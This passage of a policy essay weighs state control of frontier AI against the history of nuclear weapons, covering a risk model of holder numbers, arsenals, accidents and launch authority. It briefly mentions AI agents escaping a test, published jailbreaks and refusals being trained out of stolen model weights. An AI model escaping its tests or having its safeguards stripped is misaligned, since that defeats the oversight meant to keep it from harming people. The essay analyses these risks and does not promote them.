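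4. State control therefore makes a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, and the worst catastrophe may become worse.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after access is restricted to the chosen holders. Herd reasons similarly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. If fewer actors have AGI, he expects fewer reckless deployments and less malicious use, but also a more hostile race and a dangerous concentration of power. He leaves open whether government control would be good on balance.

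Mistakes, races and abuse need different remedies. If agents escape from a government test by mistake, as OpenAI's agents did from a company's test, better isolation would help. In a race, a government knowingly skips tests because it fears that a rival will finish first, so it needs some assurance about what the rival is doing. Neither better engineering nor a treaty with a rival will stop abuse by a government that wants to use the model against its own citizens.

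A state can usually do more harm with an AI model than a private user can, because it can combine the model with other resources. It can run thousands of copies, use its spies to help choose targets, and carry on for years without fear of arrest. A gang that breaks into a power grid can demand a ransom, while a state can shut the grid down just as it launches an invasion.

Pathogens are an important exception, because a small group that releases one can do about as much harm as a state. In biology, then, the power of the remaining holders hardly weakens the argument for having few of them. In hacking, that argument depends much more on how bad a state's attacks could be.

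### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that *n* holders have a dangerous capability and that each has the same yearly chance *p* of using it catastrophically. A single holder gets through the year without doing so with probability 1 − p. If the holders act independently, these probabilities multiply, so all of them get through the year with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophic use is the remainder:

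Yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Let p be 0.1 percent, and compare 1,000 private holders with nine states, which is how many have nuclear weapons.

| Holders | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years | Time until the risk reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | About 8 months |
| 9 | 0.9% | 36% | About 77 years |

Cutting the number of holders to nine lowers the yearly risk about seventyfold. But if each holder has a small chance of causing a catastrophe each year, nine holders have 450 such chances over 50 years, which add up to a large risk.

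The formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad. To include severity, let *L* be the average harm from one catastrophic use. The expected harm per year is then roughly n × p × L. If a private holder's catastrophe kills 10,000 people, 1,000 private holders cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year. Nine states cause the same average if each catastrophe kills about 1.1 million. The gain from having fewer holders disappears if a state's catastrophe is, on average, about 111 times (1,000 divided by nine) as harmful as a private holder's. Someone especially concerned about disasters from which civilization could not recover might reject state control at a much lower ratio.

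This break-even point applies only if the states would not otherwise have had the capability. Suppose instead that they would have it anyway, so that the original 1,000 holders are 991 private ones and nine states. If a private catastrophe counts as one unit of harm and a state's as 100, the expected harm is 0.99 units a year from the private holders and 0.90 from the states. Removing the private holders cuts the total by about half, from 1.89 to 0.90. In this example, state control would backfire only if having the capability to themselves more than doubled the harm the states caused, perhaps because their victims had lost the tools to defend themselves.

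### How the assumptions change the result

The example assumes that p is the same for everyone. States may be more careful than private users, since they can screen their staff and wait, but they also have reasons to attack that most private users lack, such as winning a war. If a state's yearly chance were 1 percent and a private holder's stayed at 0.1 percent, the nine states would produce a risk of almost 9 percent a year. The break-even ratio would fall from 111 to 11, and the example would overstate the benefit of state control. If a state's chance were instead a tenth of a private holder's, the ratio would rise to about 1,100, and the example would understate the benefit.

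The figure of 0.1 percent is surely too high for ordinary members of the public, but there are far more than 1,000 of them. If one user in a million is a willing attacker, the leading systems have about 700 such attackers. If one in a thousand of those attackers succeeded in a given year, we would expect 0.7 catastrophes a year, close to the one a year in the example, and the break-even ratio would be about 78. So the comparison depends heavily on how many willing attackers would succeed, but not on there being exactly 1,000 holders.

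The assumption of independence fails in several ways. Private attackers copy one another, and a published jailbreak can help many of them on the same day. States also watch their rivals, and the Cairo Review warns that the US and China each read the other's controls over its AI companies as preparation for military use. This is a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If each then tests less and deploys faster, p rises for both, and the example understates the risk. But fear of retaliation could also make states more cautious, which would lower p. Rivals can also cooperate, and Herd points out that the US and the Soviet Union did so to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

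States may also react to an attack after it has happened. In the extreme case, if one of the nine uses the capability, all do. With each state's p still at 0.1 percent, the yearly chance of any catastrophe falls from 0.9 to 0.1 percent, but any catastrophe now involves attacks by all nine states. If the harms add up, the expected harm stays the same. But a war may well do more damage than nine separate attacks, in which case the original example, which treats the attacks as independent, overstates the chance of catastrophe and understates the harm.

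Treating n as constant makes state control look better than it is, because secrets leak and other developers catch up. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose nine states keep the capability to themselves for one year, after which 1,000 holders have it. The risk over the two years is 64 percent, compared with 86 percent if all 1,000 had it from the start, so the restriction in effect removes one year of exposure. The benefit is larger if defenders use that year to repair their systems, which lowers both p and L afterward, and smaller if users abroad respond to US controls by switching to Chinese open-weight models, as The Cairo Review expects some to do.

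The number of holders also depends on the form of state control. Testing before release can add a holder, because the testing agency gets to use the model as well as the developer. Requiring users to be approved reduces the number of people with access, but the developer still has the model. Export controls deny foreigners access and give their governments a reason to build their own models. A non-voting equity stake does not change the number. A compulsory order can reduce it by making a company stop supplying a model, or increase it by making the company give the military a copy. Full ownership replaces the company with the state, although many of the same engineers would probably still run the model.

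## Nuclear weapons in the hands of states

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed it. As far as anyone outside these governments knows, no terrorist group, company or private person has had one in the more than eighty years they have existed. No state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

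Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Some countries have even got rid of their weapons. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s and dismantled them in the early 1990s, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

### How states kept the bomb to themselves

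The most important control on nuclear weapons is physical, because the plants that make their plutonium or highly enriched uranium are expensive to build and hard to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had plenty of money and bought a sheep station in Australia partly to look for uranium, but it never came close to building a nuclear weapon.

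Secrecy did less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the American bomb design to the Soviet Union in 1945, and the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Both men were trusted insiders in a state program. Libya still had no bomb when it gave up its program in 2003, because it had drawings and centrifuge parts but was far from having a working enrichment plant.

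Governments report how much nuclear material they have, and IAEA inspectors check the reports with measurements, seals and cameras. This works well at sites that a government has declared. But Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared reactors, and the inspectors learned how far the program had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since gained wider rights of access in countries that agree to them.

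Most countries accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs but promised to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

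Nearly every government has consented to this arrangement by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and no gatekeeper for AI has such broad consent. But many governments consented in return for disarmament that has not happened. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the nuclear-armed states appear to plan on keeping large arsenals indefinitely, against the spirit of the treaty. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, which its president called "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The main obstacle was a paragraph about Iran's nuclear program, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

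Governments also had to keep their own soldiers and allies from using the weapons without permission. In 1960 members of the US Congress touring NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to fly, with only one American sentry standing by. The United States then began to fit its warheads with *permissive action links*, locks that keep a warhead from arming until someone enters a code held by higher command.

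The locks were unpopular with officers who worried more about a failed launch than an unauthorized one. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force had for years set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch, but the Air Force denies this.

### The arms race in numbers

A state's *stockpile* is all the nuclear warheads in its military's custody, whether deployed or stored, except retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The two largest stockpiles grew at different times.

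| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| At or near the peak | 31,255 (1967) | 39,197 (1985) |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 37,000 |
| 2026 | About 3,700 | About 4,400 |

The US government has declassified its past stockpile figures. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, puts the peak at 31,255 at the end of fiscal year 1967 (*Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, 2024), though some histories put it a year earlier. The Soviet figures are outsiders' estimates, and the figure of 39,197 is far less precise than it looks. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy in the 1990s, said the Soviet stockpile peaked at 45,000 in 1986.

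Estimates of the peak number of warheads worldwide also differ because researchers count different things. Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists put the peak at about 70,300 in 1986, while the national stockpiles then add up to somewhat over 60,000. The larger figure apparently includes retired warheads, as does the federation's total of 12,187 for the beginning of 2026.

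Of those 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 are in stockpiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026) give the same number in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The same two researchers lead the work on both estimates, so the match is weaker confirmation than a match between independent estimates would be. Kristensen and Korda count 4,012 warheads deployed with missiles and aircraft, of which 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert. The United States and Russia hold about 83 percent of the world's stockpiled warheads.

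The total is still falling, but only because those two countries are taking apart warheads they retired earlier. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

China is probably adding warheads faster than any other country. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 620, whereas the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China seems to have enough plutonium and enriched uranium for that, but would need to produce more to go far beyond 1,000.

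Even the figure of 620 is uncertain, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the warheads inside them. The researchers can match the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 only by assuming that China's new silos hold up to 160 warheads. If China had 1,500 warheads by 2035, as the Pentagon once projected, it would have less than half as many as the United States has now.

### How the numbers fell

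The United States and the Soviet Union made their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear forces, SALT I, in 1972. It limited missile launchers rather than warheads, so both sides could fit several warheads to each missile without breaking the agreement. The estimated Soviet stockpile grew from about 11,600 warheads in 1970 to more than 39,000 in 1985.

The United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals after relations between them improved. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* describes how this helped prepare the way for two treaties. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole category of missiles, and START I of 1991 required large reductions in long-range weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W.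 Bush also withdrew most US short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar steps days later.

Kristensen and his colleagues point out that most of the decline in nuclear arsenals took place in the 1990s, though officials often credit arms control agreements for it. Treaties probably helped most by letting each side check that the other was making cuts that both already wanted because the Cold War had ended.

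The cuts are also partly reversible. The United States dismantled 1,369 warheads in 1994 but only 184 in 2020, according to NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). It still stores in Texas about 20,000 plutonium cores from old warheads, so it could build more bombs without producing new plutonium.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the U.S. and Russian arsenals. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). The treaty did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons, so Russia could comply and still have thousands more. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

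President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump instead called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026). He wants China to take part, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both countries saw a need for talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In May, however, no negotiations to limit arsenals were under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*.

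On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

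It is too early to say whether the end of New START has led to larger stockpiles, because the latest estimates mostly describe the situation around the time it expired. Under the treaty, the two governments declared how many weapons they had deployed, and researchers now have to estimate those numbers. Military planners still have spy satellites and other secret sources, but they too have lost a way to check their worst assumptions.

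### Why the stockpiles outgrew any plausible use

In the 1960s, Pentagon analysts calculated how much damage various numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked there, published the results in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 warheads reached their targets, they would kill about 30 percent of the population and destroy about 76 percent of industry. With 800, the share of industry destroyed would rise only to 77 percent. The United States had about 31,000 warheads at the time. Many were much smaller than a megaton, and a surprise attack could have destroyed others on the ground, but these reasons might justify a few thousand warheads rather than 31,000.

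The security dilemma explains part of the excess. A missile that can deter an attack can usually also start one. When the United States built more missiles, Soviet planners could not be sure whether it meant to deter an attack or launch one, so they prepared for the worse case and the Soviet Union built more too. American planners then had the same doubt, and the buildup could continue even if neither government wanted a war.

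China's nuclear buildup may be a current example of a state alarming a rival by arming to feel safer. The nuclear expert Tong Zhao argues that the buildup came largely from a belief in Beijing that looking weak invited American assertiveness, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. American officials now cite China's growing arsenal as a danger to the United States.

The choice of targets made the problem worse. *Counterforce* targeting means aiming at the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Suppose planners want two warheads for every enemy silo, in case one fails. If the enemy builds 100 new silos, the planners ask for 200 more warheads. If they put each of those in its own silo, an enemy who plans the same way will want 400 more, and so on. Targeting cities doesn't create this cycle, because the number of large cities stays about the same however many missiles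 anyone builds.

Defenders of counterforce have a serious moral argument, since the alternative is to threaten millions of civilians. A president's threat to destroy Soviet cities in response to a limited attack is also hard to believe, because the president would know that American cities would be next. But a country that can destroy most of its enemy's missiles gives that enemy a reason to launch them early in a crisis, before it loses them.

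Rivalry between the US armed services added weapons that no overall plan required. The Air Force had the Genie, a nuclear rocket for shooting down enemy bombers. The Navy had nuclear depth charges, and the Army had the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that a few soldiers could fire from a jeep. The head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and long-range missiles, wanted as many as 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

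David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) describes how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided to request 950 Minuteman missiles, although he agreed with White House advisers that about 450 would be enough. When President Kennedy asked why, McNamara answered that Congress would not accept fewer. The United States eventually deployed 1,000.

Governments also built weapons to counter enemy weapons that did not exist. In the late 1950s US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach America. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of launchers and that the United States was well ahead, but the American buildup continued.

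Later forecasts have often been too high as well. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number it has still not reached. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the large increase in Russian short-range weapons the Pentagon predicted five years ago has not happened.

Estimates err in both directions. Schneider (2026) argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging China's growth, and quotes a US commander who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". Still, planners have more reason to fear guessing too low, because underestimating an enemy may lose a war, while overestimating it wastes money.

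### Accidents and false alarms

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how safely the US military handled its nuclear weapons. He compared two theories about organizations that run dangerous technology. According to the more hopeful one, *high reliability theory*, an organization can avoid nearly all serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, install backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. In the other, *normal accidents theory*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and react so quickly, that small failures will eventually combine into a large one before anyone can intervene.

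Sagan expected nuclear weapons to support the hopeful theory, because no warhead had ever exploded by accident. After reviewing military records and interviewing officers, he concluded that the pessimistic theory explained more of what he found.

One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so pilots heard the signal to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons and believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and stopped them.

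Sagan also found that backups can create new dangers. In the 1960s a B-52 bomber carrying hydrogen bombs regularly circled the US radar station at Thule in Greenland. If the station went silent, the bomber's crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the station. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion would have silenced both the station and the bomber, which is what commanders in America would have expected at the start of a Soviet attack.

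The accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, came closer to a nuclear explosion. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 with a fuel leak broke up in midair, killing three of its crew, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had an explosive power of nearly 4 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming steps as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The other bomb sank deep into a muddy field, where part of its uranium remains.

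False warnings raise a different danger, that a government will start a war because it thinks the other side already has. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned they had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. The next year, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused more false warnings.

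The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on September 26, 1983, at a tense time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning center near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was unreliable. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm before ground radar could confirm or rule out an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Petrov removed one step towards war, but some historians doubt that Soviet leaders would have fired back on a satellite warning alone, so we cannot say that he prevented one.

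In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were supposed to load a B-52 with cruise missiles carrying dummy warheads, but six of the missiles had real nuclear ones. The plane stood on the airfield overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana, where it stood for hours more before someone noticed the real warheads. For about 36 hours, the Air Force did not know that six of its nuclear warheads were missing. Several people in turn had skipped checks, each of which would have caught the error. The following year, the defense secretary dismissed the two top leaders of the Air Force, partly over this incident.

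Sagan thinks organizations learn less from near-misses than they should. Officers who report one may damage their own careers, and their superiors are tempted to treat it as proof that the safeguards work. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from correcting these organizations. Jones wrote his review of the Goldsboro accident in 1969, but the public did not see it until 2013.

### One person's decision

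In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, without the agreement of Congress or the defense secretary. An officer stays near the president with a briefcase of attack plans, and the president proves his identity with a code from a card. Officers further down the chain of command check that the order is genuine. They can refuse an illegal order, but they are not responsible for judging whether a legal one is wise.

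President Truman wanted civilians to decide whether to use nuclear weapons because he did not trust generals to treat the bomb as more than a bigger weapon. The need for speed later became the main reason for leaving the decision to the president alone. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive. After detection, checks and a briefing, the president might have less than ten minutes to launch America's land-based missiles before they were destroyed.

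The informal safeguards are weak. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary in 1974, later said that during Richard Nixon's last days in office he had told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders. His legal power to give that instruction is doubtful.

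Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that this arrangement bypasses democratic consent. She takes from Hobbes and Locke the idea that people form a state to protect themselves from injury, and concludes that a constitution should make it hard to go to war. In the United States, Congress has to debate and declare a war, and a large part of the population then has to fight it. People who think the war is wrong can refuse to enlist, soldiers can desert, and civilians can refuse to supply them. A president who wants a long conventional war therefore needs millions of people to keep cooperating.

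Nuclear weapons remove both restraints, because a president can kill tens of millions of people with the help of a few hundred officers, before Congress has met. Scarry argues that a country with such weapons is in this respect a monarchy, however democratic the rest of its government is. She wants to abolish the weapons, because sharing the decision among a few more officials would still leave out nearly everyone.

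Part of her case depends on an unusual reading of the Second Amendment, in which the right to bear arms guarantees that the whole population shares authority over the use of force. Her argument about Congress is strong enough without this reading. Her critics can answer that voters choose the president knowing about this power and that Congress pays for the weapons every year, but paying for an army has never counted as consent to every war it might fight.

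No legislature could vote while missiles were in the air, so critics also have a good reply when a president is deciding how to answer an attack. But a president thinking of striking first would usually have time to ask. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a law barring a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war, but Congress has never passed it.

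Voters also know less about the weapons than they used to. Britain stopped publishing the size of its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would no longer disclose figures for its arsenal. The US government published its total from 2010 to 2018 but has since kept the figures for some years secret.

### Stockpiles, deterrence and the chance of war

The roughly 70,000 warheads that states built show how much harm states could do, but not how likely they are to do it. The Cuban missile crisis, probably the most dangerous moment of the Cold War, came when the world had about half as many warheads as in 1986. By 1986 relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving, and Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing the weapons.

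The possible harm from a nuclear war does not rise in proportion to the number of warheads. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 how many people would starve if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. In their models, a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 warheads could kill more than 5 billion people, and a war between India and Pakistan with 250 could kill more than 2 billion. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, but if the estimates are roughly right, a state can threaten a large share of the possible harm with a small fraction of the warheads.

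A larger arsenal requires more loading and more flights, which create more chances for a mistake like the one at Minot. But a very small arsenal may tempt an enemy to destroy it in a single strike. The number of weapons on high alert probably affects the risk of disaster more than the total does, because those are the weapons a government could launch on a false warning.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons had made war between their owners much less likely. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he reasoned that leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge how the war will go. They can hardly misjudge a nuclear war, since anyone can see that losing a few cities would outweigh whatever they hoped to win. Waltz thought a state needs only enough warheads to be sure that some would survive an attack, so the superpowers had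 far more than they needed. He also concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states could make the world more peaceful.

The record gives him some support. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for over forty years without fighting each other directly, and India and Pakistan kept their 1999 war limited to a small part of Kashmir. But that war began a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan may have started it because it thought its new weapons would keep India from hitting back hard. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers from fighting even without the bomb, though there is no way to test whether he was right.

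Deterrence is also a better argument for keeping nuclear weapons in the hands of states than for Waltz's hope that more states will acquire them. It works on governments because they have cities and territory that an enemy could destroy in return, and a terrorist group may have neither. If Waltz is right, the states that hold the bomb are less dangerous than one would guess from the total number of warheads, while a terrorist group with a single bomb could be more dangerous than any of them.

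The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent a year, there would still be a 44 percent chance of getting through those 81 years without one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 92 percent. The record is therefore little help in distinguishing between these two annual risks, though the first implies about a 40 percent chance of a nuclear war over the next 50 years and the second about 5 percent. The record does count against much higher risks, because at 3.7 percent a year there would be less than a 5 percent chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war.

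People interpret the evidence from near-misses in opposite ways. Those who agree with Waltz can point out that someone caught every false alarm. A skeptic can answer that a risky system would also have many narrow escapes before one ended in disaster. If there were 20 serious incidents, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would still be about two in three.

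At NORAD in 1979, officers stopped the false alarm by checking the warning against the sensors, as their procedures required, so the system deserves much of the credit. Petrov had to decide before he had any such confirmation. He later said that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought that if one of them had been on duty that night, they would have reported the warning to their superiors as real.

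## Whether the nuclear comparison holds for AI

People compare AI with nuclear weapons for two purposes. Some want governments to control AI the way they control nuclear weapons. Sam Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have both suggested an international agency for AI like the IAEA. Such an agency could work only if inspectors could find AI and governments could withhold it, as they can with uranium. Others use the comparison to warn about what states do when they believe a technology could decide wars. That warning applies as long as states compete for AI, whether or not AI resembles uranium.

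Critics have mostly attacked the plan to copy nuclear controls, because the two technologies differ in ways that matter to it.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Weaker, and increasingly so as models need fewer chips |
| Cost of copying | Every bomb needs new material | Almost nothing | Stronger reason to have few holders, but less hope of keeping them few |
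| Detectability | Materials leave distinctive traces | Data centers are visible, but their use is not | Weaker |
| Civilian value | Limited | Very large | Much weaker for full ownership |
| First builders | Governments | Companies | Weaker |
| Visible thresholds | A test explosion | None | Weaker |
| Deterrence by use | Two destroyed cities | No equivalent | Weaker, because fear restrains states less |

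### Chips, copies and inspections

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Chatham House, 2023), Afina and Lewis explain that inspectors can measure the scarce materials used in nuclear bombs, and that even tiny traces can expose secret work. They think AI would be difficult or impossible to contain in this way because it is essentially software.

Defenders of the comparison reply that computing chips are a kind of bottleneck. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept this point but find the differences between the technologies more important than the similarities. They report that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated, and more so than uranium mining. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends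 on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) answers that smugglers already get advanced chips into China, that Chinese manufacturers will probably catch up, and that better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. The last objection is the most serious because chip controls become less effective as the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls, whereas a bomb will always need kilograms of nuclear material.

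Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. A small group with only a few chips cannot run thousands of copies at once, so chip controls also limit how much it can do with stolen weights.

AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. Libya bought enrichment technology and still had no weapon years later, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Klyman and Piliero add that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed. They also quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wanted a "permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that rivals would share, as the United States shared its warhead locks with the Soviet Union. But a thief can train the refusals out of a copied model, whereas a lock stays on its warhead. Easy copying makes every additional holder more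 dangerous, which is a reason to have few of them, but it is as much a problem for a ministry as for a company.

Satellites can photograph a large data center and analysts can estimate its electricity use, but neither can determine whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to find weaknesses in a foreign power grid. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so alike and so entangled that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. States could probably verify a limit on the size of data centers, but would struggle to verify each other's promises about how they use the models inside.

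### Civilian uses and private builders

A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb material. Klyman and Piliero call this a hard line between peaceful and military use, but they overstate it. France separates plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and American submarines run on highly enriched uranium. The line is still far clearer than any in AI, where the system that helps chemists find a drug may also help someone make a nerve agent.

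AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. Governments could therefore tightly control nuclear technology without doing too much harm. If a ministry owned all frontier AI, far more research and business would depend on its permission. This is a strong argument against full government ownership, but a much weaker one against government control of a few dangerous capabilities.

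The US government paid for the atomic bomb and owned it from the beginning, so it never had to take the weapon from anyone. The frontier AI models, however, were built by companies. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Private investors have also promised more money to AI than the Manhattan Project cost. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* compares the project's cost of about $30 billion in today's money with the $100 billion to $500 billion that investors have promised to Stargate, a US program to build data centers. A government that wanted custody of the frontier models would have to buy or seize them. This is easier because only a few companies are at the frontier, but so is regulating those companies.

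### Thresholds and deterrence

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could recognize five nuclear powers because each had tested a bomb, and a test is hard to hide. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy, describes how British and American aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet explosion in 1949. Some senior American officials still did not want to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. An AI model gives off no comparable physical evidence when it becomes dangerous.

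There may be no single moment when a country acquires powerful AI, as there is with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs. A treaty on AI therefore could not permanently settle which countries have the capability. Negotiators would have to revise the threshold every year or so, and each time some country would have just crossed it.

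Nuclear weapons also restrain the states that own them, because everyone knows what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But if a state demonstrates its hacking ability by using a hidden flaw to switch off part of a rival's power grid, the rival learns what to repair. The victim of a cyberattack may also not know whom to punish. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that covert attacks, including cyberattacks, undermine deterrence that relies on the threat of retaliation. Kenneth Waltz's argument that leaders will not start a war whose result they can foresee is therefore much weaker for AI.

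Nuclear weapons may still deter a country with powerful AI. James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that even an AI able to match people at most intellectual work could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could not test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, nuclear states will remain safe from invasion, but countries without nuclear weapons will not have that protection, and nuclear weapons will not deter smaller attacks such as data theft.

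### The comparison as a warning

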